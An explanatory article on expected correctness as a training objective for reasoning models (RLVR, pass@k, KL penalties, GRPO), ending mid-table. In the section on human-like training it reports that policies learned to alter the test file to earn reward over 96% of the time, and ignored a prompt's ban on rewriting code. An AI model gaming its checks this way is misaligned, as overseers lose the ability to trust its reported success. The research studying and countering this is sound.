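# Expected correctness as a training objective for language models: binary verifiers, pass rates and partial credit

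## How a language model is trained on checked answers

Expected correctness is the probability that a language model's answer to a problem passes an automatic check, averaged over a set of problems. Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, now do much of their training by raising this probability. The model produces many answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the right ones more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

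Training on checked answers comes late in a model's development. A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on the subject, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning steers it towards answers that people prefer, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict their judgements. In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers. RLVR doesn't need worked solutions, only problems that come with a final answer or a set of tests.

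### Policy, prompt, response, verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, where a response is the complete output, including any reasoning. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random with probabilities that depend on all the text so far. The same prompt therefore produces different responses on different runs. Training depends on this variation, because if every response were the same, there would be no better and worse attempts to tell apart.

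The verifier is the program that checks a response and returns a number called the reward. The simplest reward is binary. It is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from an online course on post-training, gives two simple examples. One prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy may write out pages of reasoning, but the verifier only compares its final answer, given in an agreed place such as a box, with the correct answer, 77. The other prompt asks for a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier checks that fib(10) equals 55. This is a unit test, which runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A serious coding problem comes with many unit tests, and under a binary reward the program must pass them all.

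Neither verifier checks the reasoning. A response that reaches 77 through faulty reasoning scores 1, while one that lists the primes correctly but makes a mistake in the final addition scores 0.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides the best-documented example of a real training set. The model's reasoning data consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

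Even when an answer can be checked, someone may have to build the check. The programming sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs for several thousand of their problems. The team then used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

### One training step

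DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which makes it a simple example of the loop. Each training step starts with 32 questions from the training set. The policy samples 16 responses to each question, 512 in all, and the 16 responses to one question form a group. At first, each response can be up to 32,768 tokens long.

The verifier then checks every response. Suppose it accepts 5 of the 16 responses to one question. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the 5 accepted responses become more probable and the 11 rejected ones less probable. DeepSeek used an algorithm named GRPO, which scores each response against the average for the same question. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update changes the probabilities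 of individual tokens. The updated policy then answers the next 32 questions. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps.

The loop never shows the policy a correct derivation from another source. Training increases the frequency of correct responses that the policy already produces some of the time. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, there is no correct one to reinforce.

Expected correctness is the main term in what an actual run maximises, but seldom the only one. DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed tags, although the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the signal as based solely on correct final answers. The objective also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the policy. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches of 512, so most updates used responses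 from a policy several updates old.

### Pass rate, expected correctness and pass@k

The pass rate p(x) is the probability that one response to prompt x is correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, it is the total probability that the policy puts on responses with reward 1:

p(x) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all responses y.

Because the reward r is always 0 or 1, p(x) is also the average reward on prompt x. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines p(x) the same way but calls it the success rate. Averaging p(x) over the prompts gives expected correctness, the term *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) uses for the quantity that RLVR maximises.

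Trainers cannot compute the sum exactly because there are far too many possible responses, so they estimate it by sampling. If 5 of 16 sampled responses are correct, the estimated pass rate is about 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.12. This estimate is rough but takes little compute.

Many uses of a model allow more than one attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can sample ten programs and keep whichever one works. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single prompt

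pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1, pass@k is the pass rate, and its average over prompts is expected correctness. At large k, its average over a set of problems measures coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many samples.

Take three problems, A, B and C, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

| Problem | Pass rate | Correct responses expected in a group of 16 | pass@8 |
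|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.99999999 |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | 0.996 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.077 |
| Average | 0.47 | 7.5 | 0.69 |

Expected correctness is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 = 0.47. With eight attempts at each, A and B are almost always solved at least once, but C still goes unsolved more than 90% of the time. It takes 69 attempts at C to have an even chance of at least one success. In training, about 85% of the groups of 16 responses sampled for C will contain no correct response.

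The average does not show how the successes are spread over the problems. A policy with a pass rate of 0.47 on each of the three problems would have the same expected correctness as the policy in the table, but its pass@8 would be 0.994 instead of 0.69.

Measuring pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to estimate p from n samples and put the estimate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives too low a figure on average. The formula bends downwards as p rises, so estimates of p that fall short cost more than estimates that overshoot give back. The unbiased method asks instead how likely it is that k responses, drawn without replacement from the n already sampled, are all wrong. With c correct responses among the n, the estimate is

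1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one correct response in 16 and k = 8, this gives 0.50. The naive formula gives 0.40.

### From REINFORCE to DeepSeek-R1

The mathematics is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that produce random outputs and receive a single number as a reward. He described a family of update rules, called REINFORCE, and proved that on average they move a network's weights in a direction that increases its expected reward. The rules work without a model of how the reward is produced. One of the simplest applies to a single unit with two possible outputs and a reward of 0 or 1. It makes the output more likely after a reward of 1 and changes nothing after a reward of 0.

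*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has a language model write a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset, keeps the rationales that lead to the correct answer, and fine-tunes the original model on them. The improved model then generates the next round. *STaR* notes that this procedure "can be seen as an approximation to an RL-style policy gradient objective". The reward in that objective is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the objective equals expected correctness up to a constant factor. Wrong answers contribute nothing to its gradient (the direction in which the objective rises fastest), so discarding them has the same effect.

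STaR is only an approximation because it takes the model's most likely continuation at each point instead of sampling at random, and because it makes several updates on the same batch of data. Zelikman and colleagues left a closer study of the link to future work.

They also ran into the trouble with problem C. A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the filtered dataset, so progress stops. To fix this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and then trained it on the rationale as though there had been no hint. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J model started with less than 1% accuracy at adding two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds of this method, it reached 89.5% accuracy at adding numbers of one to five digits.

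Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a fully open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the objective already used for preference tuning but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned 0. The training set held 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with an answer key and half instructions with a constraint that a program can check. They described RLVR as a simplified form of methods such as STaR, and noted that others had already trained on answer matching for mathematics alone.

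The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the eight-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verified reward, but found that the verified reward alone worked better.

*DeepSeek-R1* followed within a few months and reported much larger gains. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. During training, its average pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, though nobody had trained it to do so by example. In the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang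 and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to capacities already latent in the base model. They believe that unlocking these capacities takes "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computational resources". Some of the contrast with Tülu 3 must come from the larger base model and the harder benchmark, so comparing the two sets of figures does not isolate the effect of the change in method.

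The method is now standard. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, credit R1 with making large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece of post-training; a year earlier, it had been the last stage of the open recipes. *MInTRL* (2026) calls RLVR a central approach to post-training for complex reasoning, especially in mathematics and code, and describes its spread to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps and are rewarded according to whether the task succeeds. Barber and Denain, in a post for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated tasks used for this training.

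Training on checked answers alone is less common than the method's popularity suggests. According to the RLHF Book lecture, the clean line between verified and learned rewards is mostly a teaching device, since current training mixes several kinds. DeepSeek mixed them from the start. The last stage of training for R1, as opposed to R1-Zero, combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. One reason to mix rewards is that skill at checkable problems does not carry over to everything else. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained by RLVR mainly on mathematics trailed ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of everyday user requests. They got better results there by keeping the long reasoning and scoring the answers with a learned reward model.

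## Why the probability of a correct answer is the natural thing to maximise

The average of a binary reward is the pass rate, so *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) treats maximising expected reward and maximising average accuracy as the same goal. Maximising expected correctness targets accuracy directly, while most training objectives are less direct. For example, a developer who trains a model to predict text hopes that better prediction will bring better answers.

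A user who asks a question once and acts on the reply gets a correct answer with probability p(x). Training raises this same probability, provided that the training problems resemble the user's questions.

Training on expected correctness also needs no worked solutions, which saves labour, and it rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. *DeepSeek-R1* says the team skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. R1-Zero's results fit that hypothesis but don't prove it.

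### Comparison with imitation

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average of log π(y*|x), where y* is a supplied example answer, so the score depends on the probability of that particular text. Suppose the example answer to the question about the sum of the primes below 20 lists the primes and adds them from left to right. One policy gives this exact text a probability of 0.001 but reaches 77 by some route 95% of the time. Another gives the text a probability of 0.01 but reaches 77 only half the time. The second policy scores higher under supervised fine-tuning because it makes the example text ten times as likely, even though the first has much higher expected correctness.

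With enough examples, a model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the distribution of answers given by the people who wrote the examples, including their mistakes. A perfect imitator therefore has the same pass rate as those people, while a model trained to maximise expected correctness can exceed it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) isolated the difference in a small experiment. They trained networks to classify a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They trained one network to imitate labels drawn from one arbitrary distribution over correct answers, and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded every answer of the right parity. Both networks learned the task, but at the same accuracy the one trained by imitation had lost more of its earlier ability to classify pictures of clothing.

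The trained network forgot more when its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, was larger. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language model experiments, where reinforcement learning used a binary reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

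In a control experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfectly accurate labelling lay closest to the starting network and trained a network to imitate it. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary imitation therefore caused more forgetting because its target was arbitrary. A correctness reward sets no such target, and a policy that learns from its own samples tends to find a solution near where it started.

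### What correctness training ignores in human writing

The same freedom can be a fault, because a person's way of solving a problem often has value of its own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained models to be correct and to resemble human work at once. Their method, VARL, adds a second model called a discriminator, which learns to tell human responses from the policy's. The reward for a response is

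reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. An incorrect response earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so any habit that the policy overuses soon becomes a giveaway and loses reward.

The first task was to repair Python programs, using 22,000 training examples from a programming contest dataset, each with a human fix. Training on correctness alone produced working code, but the policy rewrote programs from scratch, although the prompt prohibited this. Imitation produced small, human-looking edits that often failed the tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as correctness training, and its edits were close in size to human ones.

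In the second task, the models wrote stories, and the "correctness" reward was another language model's verdict on whether the story was better than a human one. This tests training for a judge's approval more than training for correctness in the ordinary sense. When models were trained on the judge's reward alone, more than half of their stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate for the judge's reward alone, and produced much more varied stories.

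The third task's verifier was deliberately flawed. The model had to combine three or four integers to reach a target and return both its solution and the file of tests, so it could earn the reward by altering the tests. Policies trained on this reward after imitation altered the tests more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty towards the imitator. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Another model had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained the same trick. VARL still worked, probably because a trick is easy to detect when it becomes common in the policy's output but stays rare in the demonstrations.

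The method has its own drawbacks. It needs demonstrations as well as a verifier, adversarial training is unstable, and someone must choose the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories repeatedly rose and fell.

### What the best policies look like

The pass rate reaches its maximum of 1 for every policy that puts all of its probability on correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that such policies can be very different. One might write the same solution every time, another might spread its probability evenly over all correct solutions, and any mixture in between also scores 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also notes that the objective is flat over this whole set,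 so it favours no policy in the set over another.

How a policy divides probability among correct responses makes no difference to a user who draws one sample, but it matters if conditions change. Lochab and colleagues consider a shift that disables some of the correct responses, as when a library that one programming solution relies on stops working. If there are m correct responses and the shift can disable any s of them, a policy that spreads its probability evenly keeps a pass rate of at least 1 − s/m, while the pass rate of a policy with only one solution may fall to zero. They prove that the even spread has the highest worst-case pass rate, and add a term to the training objective that favours it. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, adding this term raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points.

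An even spread is an odd ideal for whole texts, though, because most token strings that end in a boxed 77 are rambling or nonsensical, and these would make up most of the spread. It makes more sense across distinct strategies, and Lochab and colleagues define a response as a strategy when they analyse the training dynamics.

### Adding a penalty for leaving the starting model

A KL penalty breaks the tie in a different way. Let π₀ be the starting model and p₀ its pass rate on a prompt. The penalised objective is

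E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula, and the proof is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into a single sum:

−β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β)) ).

This looks like a KL divergence from a new distribution, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. Wrong responses contribute 1 − p₀ to their total and correct ones p₀ · e^(1/β), so the total is Z = 1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^(1/β). Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

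π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out this proof for rewards in general and notes that the argument applies to each prompt separately.

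With a binary reward, π* is the starting model with the probability of every correct response multiplied by e^(1/β)/Z and that of every wrong one multiplied by 1/Z. The odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the initial odds of 1/9 are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39. The new odds are about 0.82, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 0.45.

The formula gives these optimal pass rates for problems A, B and C:

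| Problem | Starting pass rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.573 | 0.645 | 0.998 |

The same β therefore has very different effects on different problems. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate instead and calculating β from it. A target of 0.9 requires β = 0.23 if the starting pass rate is 0.1, but β = 0.45 if it is 0.5. The scale of the reward also matters, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Tülu 3 gave 10 points for a correct response, which weakens the penalty as much as dividing β by ten.

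Developers use far smaller values of β than those in the table. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes e^(1/β) a 435-digit number. At the optimum, the policy would solve any problem that the starting model had a realistic chance of solving. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, for binary rewards, successive updates of this kind add up on the log-odds scale, so moving the reference lets the gains accumulate. A penalty this weak, towards a reference that keeps moving, can slow the policy's drift but has little effect on where it ends up.

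The proportions among correct responses stay the same, because the same factor multiplies all of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress the drawback of this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the starting model, it is also 15 times as likely under the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. Their title is too strong for binary rewards, because the optimal policy keeps whatever variety the starting model had among its correct responses. They propose raising the reward of the less likely correct responses by just enough to make all correct responses equally probable at the optimum.

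The formula also helps to explain why a KL penalty did so little to prevent altered tests in Damani and colleagues' third task. They attribute this to the penalty being applied token by token, since a response that cheats can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A simpler reason is that both responses earn a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor. On a problem that the starting model could pass only by cheating, a weak penalty leads to cheating almost every time.

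As β approaches zero, π* approaches the starting model's distribution conditioned on the response being correct. A developer could sample from that limiting distribution by drawing responses from the starting model until one passes, which takes 100 samples on average for problem C. In the ideal case, then, the trained model does in one sample what would otherwise take many samples and a verifier, which is perhaps the best argument for this kind of training.

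A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman gives a toy example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. In his restricted policy, the last token can depend only on the middle one. Nine sequences are correct, but at β = 0.2 the best policy he found put 97% of its probability on three of them: 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the ideal distribution, but they had lower pass rates, and the objective depends mostly on the pass rate when β is small. It is harder to establish whether large language models are limited in a comparable way.

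### Success amplification under GRPO

GRPO changes this calculation slightly, because it divides the difference between each reward and the group's average by the standard deviation, which for a binary reward is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens when each round of training finds the best policy for these rescaled rewards and the next round starts from its pass rate. If p is the pass rate after one round, the odds after the next are

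odds = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp( 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)) ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the earlier formula with β multiplied by the standard deviation. Since that is never more than one half, the penalty is at most about half as strong as β suggests.

With p₀ = 0.1 and β = 2, the pass rate goes from 0.1 to 0.37, then to 0.24, and settles at about 0.26. This is a fixed point, meaning that the rule maps it to itself. Without the rescaling, the optimum would be 0.155. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p₀ for any β, as long as p₀ is strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds after each round are higher than the starting model's.

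Mroueh proves convergence only for pass rates that start close enough to a fixed point, and only if the rule is not too steep there. With β = 5 and p₀ = 0.001, the pass rate keeps jumping up and down. Mroueh also assumes that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible policies, that the reference model stays fixed, and that GRPO runs without clipping, its usual limit on the size of an update. If the total error in real training stays small, the pass rate ends up near the fixed point.

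Mroueh tested the theory with a model of half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using β = 0.1. Average accuracy on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely changed on questions that the model never solved at the start. The overall gain is in the direction the theory predicts but much smaller. With this β, the formula gives a fixed point above 0.999 even for a question that starts at one success in 100,000. Questions with no chance of success explain part of the gap. The rest must come from imperfect optimisation and from testing on questions outside the training set, which the theory does not cover.

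### Objections and replies

Expected correctness suits a user who takes one sample, but many users take more. R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and the most common answer counted. Given enough samples, such a vote is already almost certain to be correct on a problem with a pass rate of 0.6. Training that raises the pass rate to 0.9 then gains very little, although expected correctness on that problem rises by 0.3. A developer who knows how users will sample can maximise a measure that matches that use, such as pass@k.

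The result also depends on which prompts the developer includes, because all prompts share the same parameters and a limited number of training steps. Without those limits, the model could reach the optimum for each prompt without affecting the others. Suppose a training set holds 98 problems like A and one each like B and C. Solving C every time would add 0.01 to the objective, while solving the problems like A every time would add 0.1. Some researchers argue that the average logarithm of the pass rate is a more principled target, which would give C far more weight. No choice of objective makes up for missing prompts. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero only on reasoning problems and found it weak at writing and open-ended questions.

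A check of the final answer ignores everything else about a response. A correct response of 50,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 500, although it costs the user about a hundred times more to generate. R1-Zero's responses grew so long that DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, and accuracy then jumped. The model also mixed English and Chinese, which made its reasoning hard to read. Faulty reasoning and lucky guesses get full reward whenever the final answer is right.

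When correctness leaves out something that matters, the usual fix is to add a term for it to the reward. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. A length penalty works the same way. If the penalty is 0.00001 per token, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the pass rate by more than 0.1. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, because correctness alone doesn't determine it. If the added term is a learned model, the policy may also learn to exploit it. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen this happen during long training runs.

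Damani and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by the discriminator score partly to avoid choosing how to weight them. When they added the two instead, results on bug fixing hardly changed, but in the task with the exploitable tests a cheating response could still get the reward for passing. Multiplication still trades one against the other, because the expected reward is the pass rate times the average discriminator score among correct responses. A policy with a pass rate of 0.6 and an average score of 0.45 has an expected reward of 0.27, higher than the 0.24 for a policy with a pass rate of 0.8 and an average score of 0.3.

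## How right and wrong samples become a gradient

To raise the pass rate p(x), a trainer needs its gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the policy's parameters affects p(x). The gradient is hard to compute directly because the verifier has no useful derivative and the sum over responses has too many terms. REINFORCE avoids both problems by using an identity from calculus.

### The gradient of the pass rate

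The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Putting this into the formula for the pass rate gives

∇p(x) = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) = E[r · ∇ log π(y|x)].

The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient contains no derivative of the verifier. The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, which a trainer can estimate by sampling. The vector ∇ log π(y|x) is the score of response y, and a step along it makes y more likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier, even a token in a faulty step.

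With a binary reward, wrong responses add nothing to the average gradient. Each correct response contributes ∇ log π(y|x), the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use if y were an example answer. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained writes the examples. The number of examples for each problem therefore depends on its pass rate.

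### Baselines

Trainers rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a number b, called a baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged because scores average to zero:

E[∇ log π] = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

So E[(r − b) · ∇ log π] = ∇p − b · 0 = ∇p. The baseline b may differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

A baseline b changes the noise in the gradient estimate. If all scores have about the same length, the average squared length of a one-response estimate is proportional to E[(r − b)²], which equals p without a baseline and falls to p(1 − p) at the best choice, b = p. That is a drop from 0.9 to 0.09 for problem A but only from 0.01 to 0.0099 for problem C, so a baseline helps mostly on problems that the policy usually solves. It does little for hard problems, where, according to *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*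 (2025), most samples give no signal and the rare one that does causes an outsized jump.

The zero average also gives a second formula for the gradient. Let s₊ be the average score of the correct responses and s₋ that of the wrong ones. Then p · s₊ + (1 − p) · s₋ = 0, and it follows that

∇p = p · s₊ = −(1 − p) · s₋ = p(1 − p) · (s₊ − s₋).

The gradient is thus a contrast between right and wrong responses, multiplied by a factor that is largest at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at pass rates of 0 and 1.

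### The RLOO and GRPO advantages

The number that multiplies a response's score is its advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to supply the baseline. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, takes it from the rest of the group instead:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (average reward of the other N − 1 responses).

Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) took RLOO from Kool and colleagues (2019) and applied it to preference tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues found that even plain policy gradients beat PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so noisy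 gradients do less harm than in a network trained from scratch.

The GRPO advantage uses the average r̄ and the standard deviation σ of the whole group:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ.

In a group of eight responses with two correct, the average reward is 0.25. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven responses, so a correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so a correct response gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This standard deviation uses a divisor of N, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). With a divisor of N − 1, the advantages would be +1.62 and −0.54.

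| Correct out of 8 | RLOO: correct | RLOO: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −0.29 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the rarer outcome gets the larger multiplier. Including a response's own reward in the average is harmless, because rᵢ − r̄ is the RLOO advantage multiplied by (N − 1)/N. Dividing by σ matters more. Because σ differs from problem to problem, the division changes the objective that the algorithm in effect maximises.

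### Groups without a signal

The first and last rows of the table are the weak point of both methods. When all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This happens with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

With groups of 16, the chance that all responses get the same reward is 19% for problem A, 0.003% for problem B and 85% for problem C. Larger groups reduce the chance for problem C to 53% with 64 responses and 8% with 256, but the trainer then has to generate 256 responses to find two or three correct ones.

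Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, measured how much of the missing signal comes from small groups. Their 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on the first try, but 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. At a checkpoint partway through training, every response was correct in 35.3% of groups of four, but in only 10.2% of groups of 256. Most of the problems that gave no signal were therefore neither impossible nor fully mastered. The paper proposes sampling some problems more than others, for example by sampling a problem until it has yielded a set number of correct responses. It reports that this converges up to twice as fast as GRPO for the same total number of samples. Partial credit might also help, because it can give different scores to responses that a binary reward marks as equally wrong.

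### Filtering and the choice of problems

The most common remedy is to discard the empty groups. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 responses per prompt, drops every group that is all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch holds 512 mixed groups. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this dynamic sampling. Without it, each batch contains fewer mixed groups as the policy learns to solve more of the training set, and the gradient gets noisier.

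The dropped groups would have contributed zero gradient, so filtering them out does not change the direction of the expected gradient. It makes the average step larger and less noisy, much as a bigger batch would.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another, so the last eight points are the gain from adding dynamic sampling to the other four, and its effect alone may differ. They also report that training took no longer overall, because the extra sampling reduced the number of steps needed.

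*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit. With groups of eight responses, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and it used more compute. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the inferior ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, so either the explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different rule.

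Developers also choose problems before training starts, and the factor p(1 − p) gives them a reason to prefer problems of medium difficulty. Xiong, Ye and colleagues cite the practice of keeping only problems on which the model gets between two and five of eight responses right. Under this rule, problem B has an 82% chance of staying in the training set, problem A about 4% and problem C about 0.3%. The rule makes good use of compute early on, but it measures difficulty only once. After some training, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 may reach 0.95, while problem C may reach medium difficulty but is no longer in the set. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes DA3PO, an extension of DAPO that instead increases the advantage of the rare correct responses that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts.

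### Training on only the right or only the wrong responses

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training on correct responses alone was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding groups in which every response was wrong, not to its normalisation. It is therefore unclear what the wrong responses contribute.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with eight responses per problem. One version learned only from correct responses, each with a multiplier of +1, and another only from wrong ones, each with −1. A third, weighted version used +0.1 and −1. For the tests they drew 256 responses per problem. The results,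 in per cent, were:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
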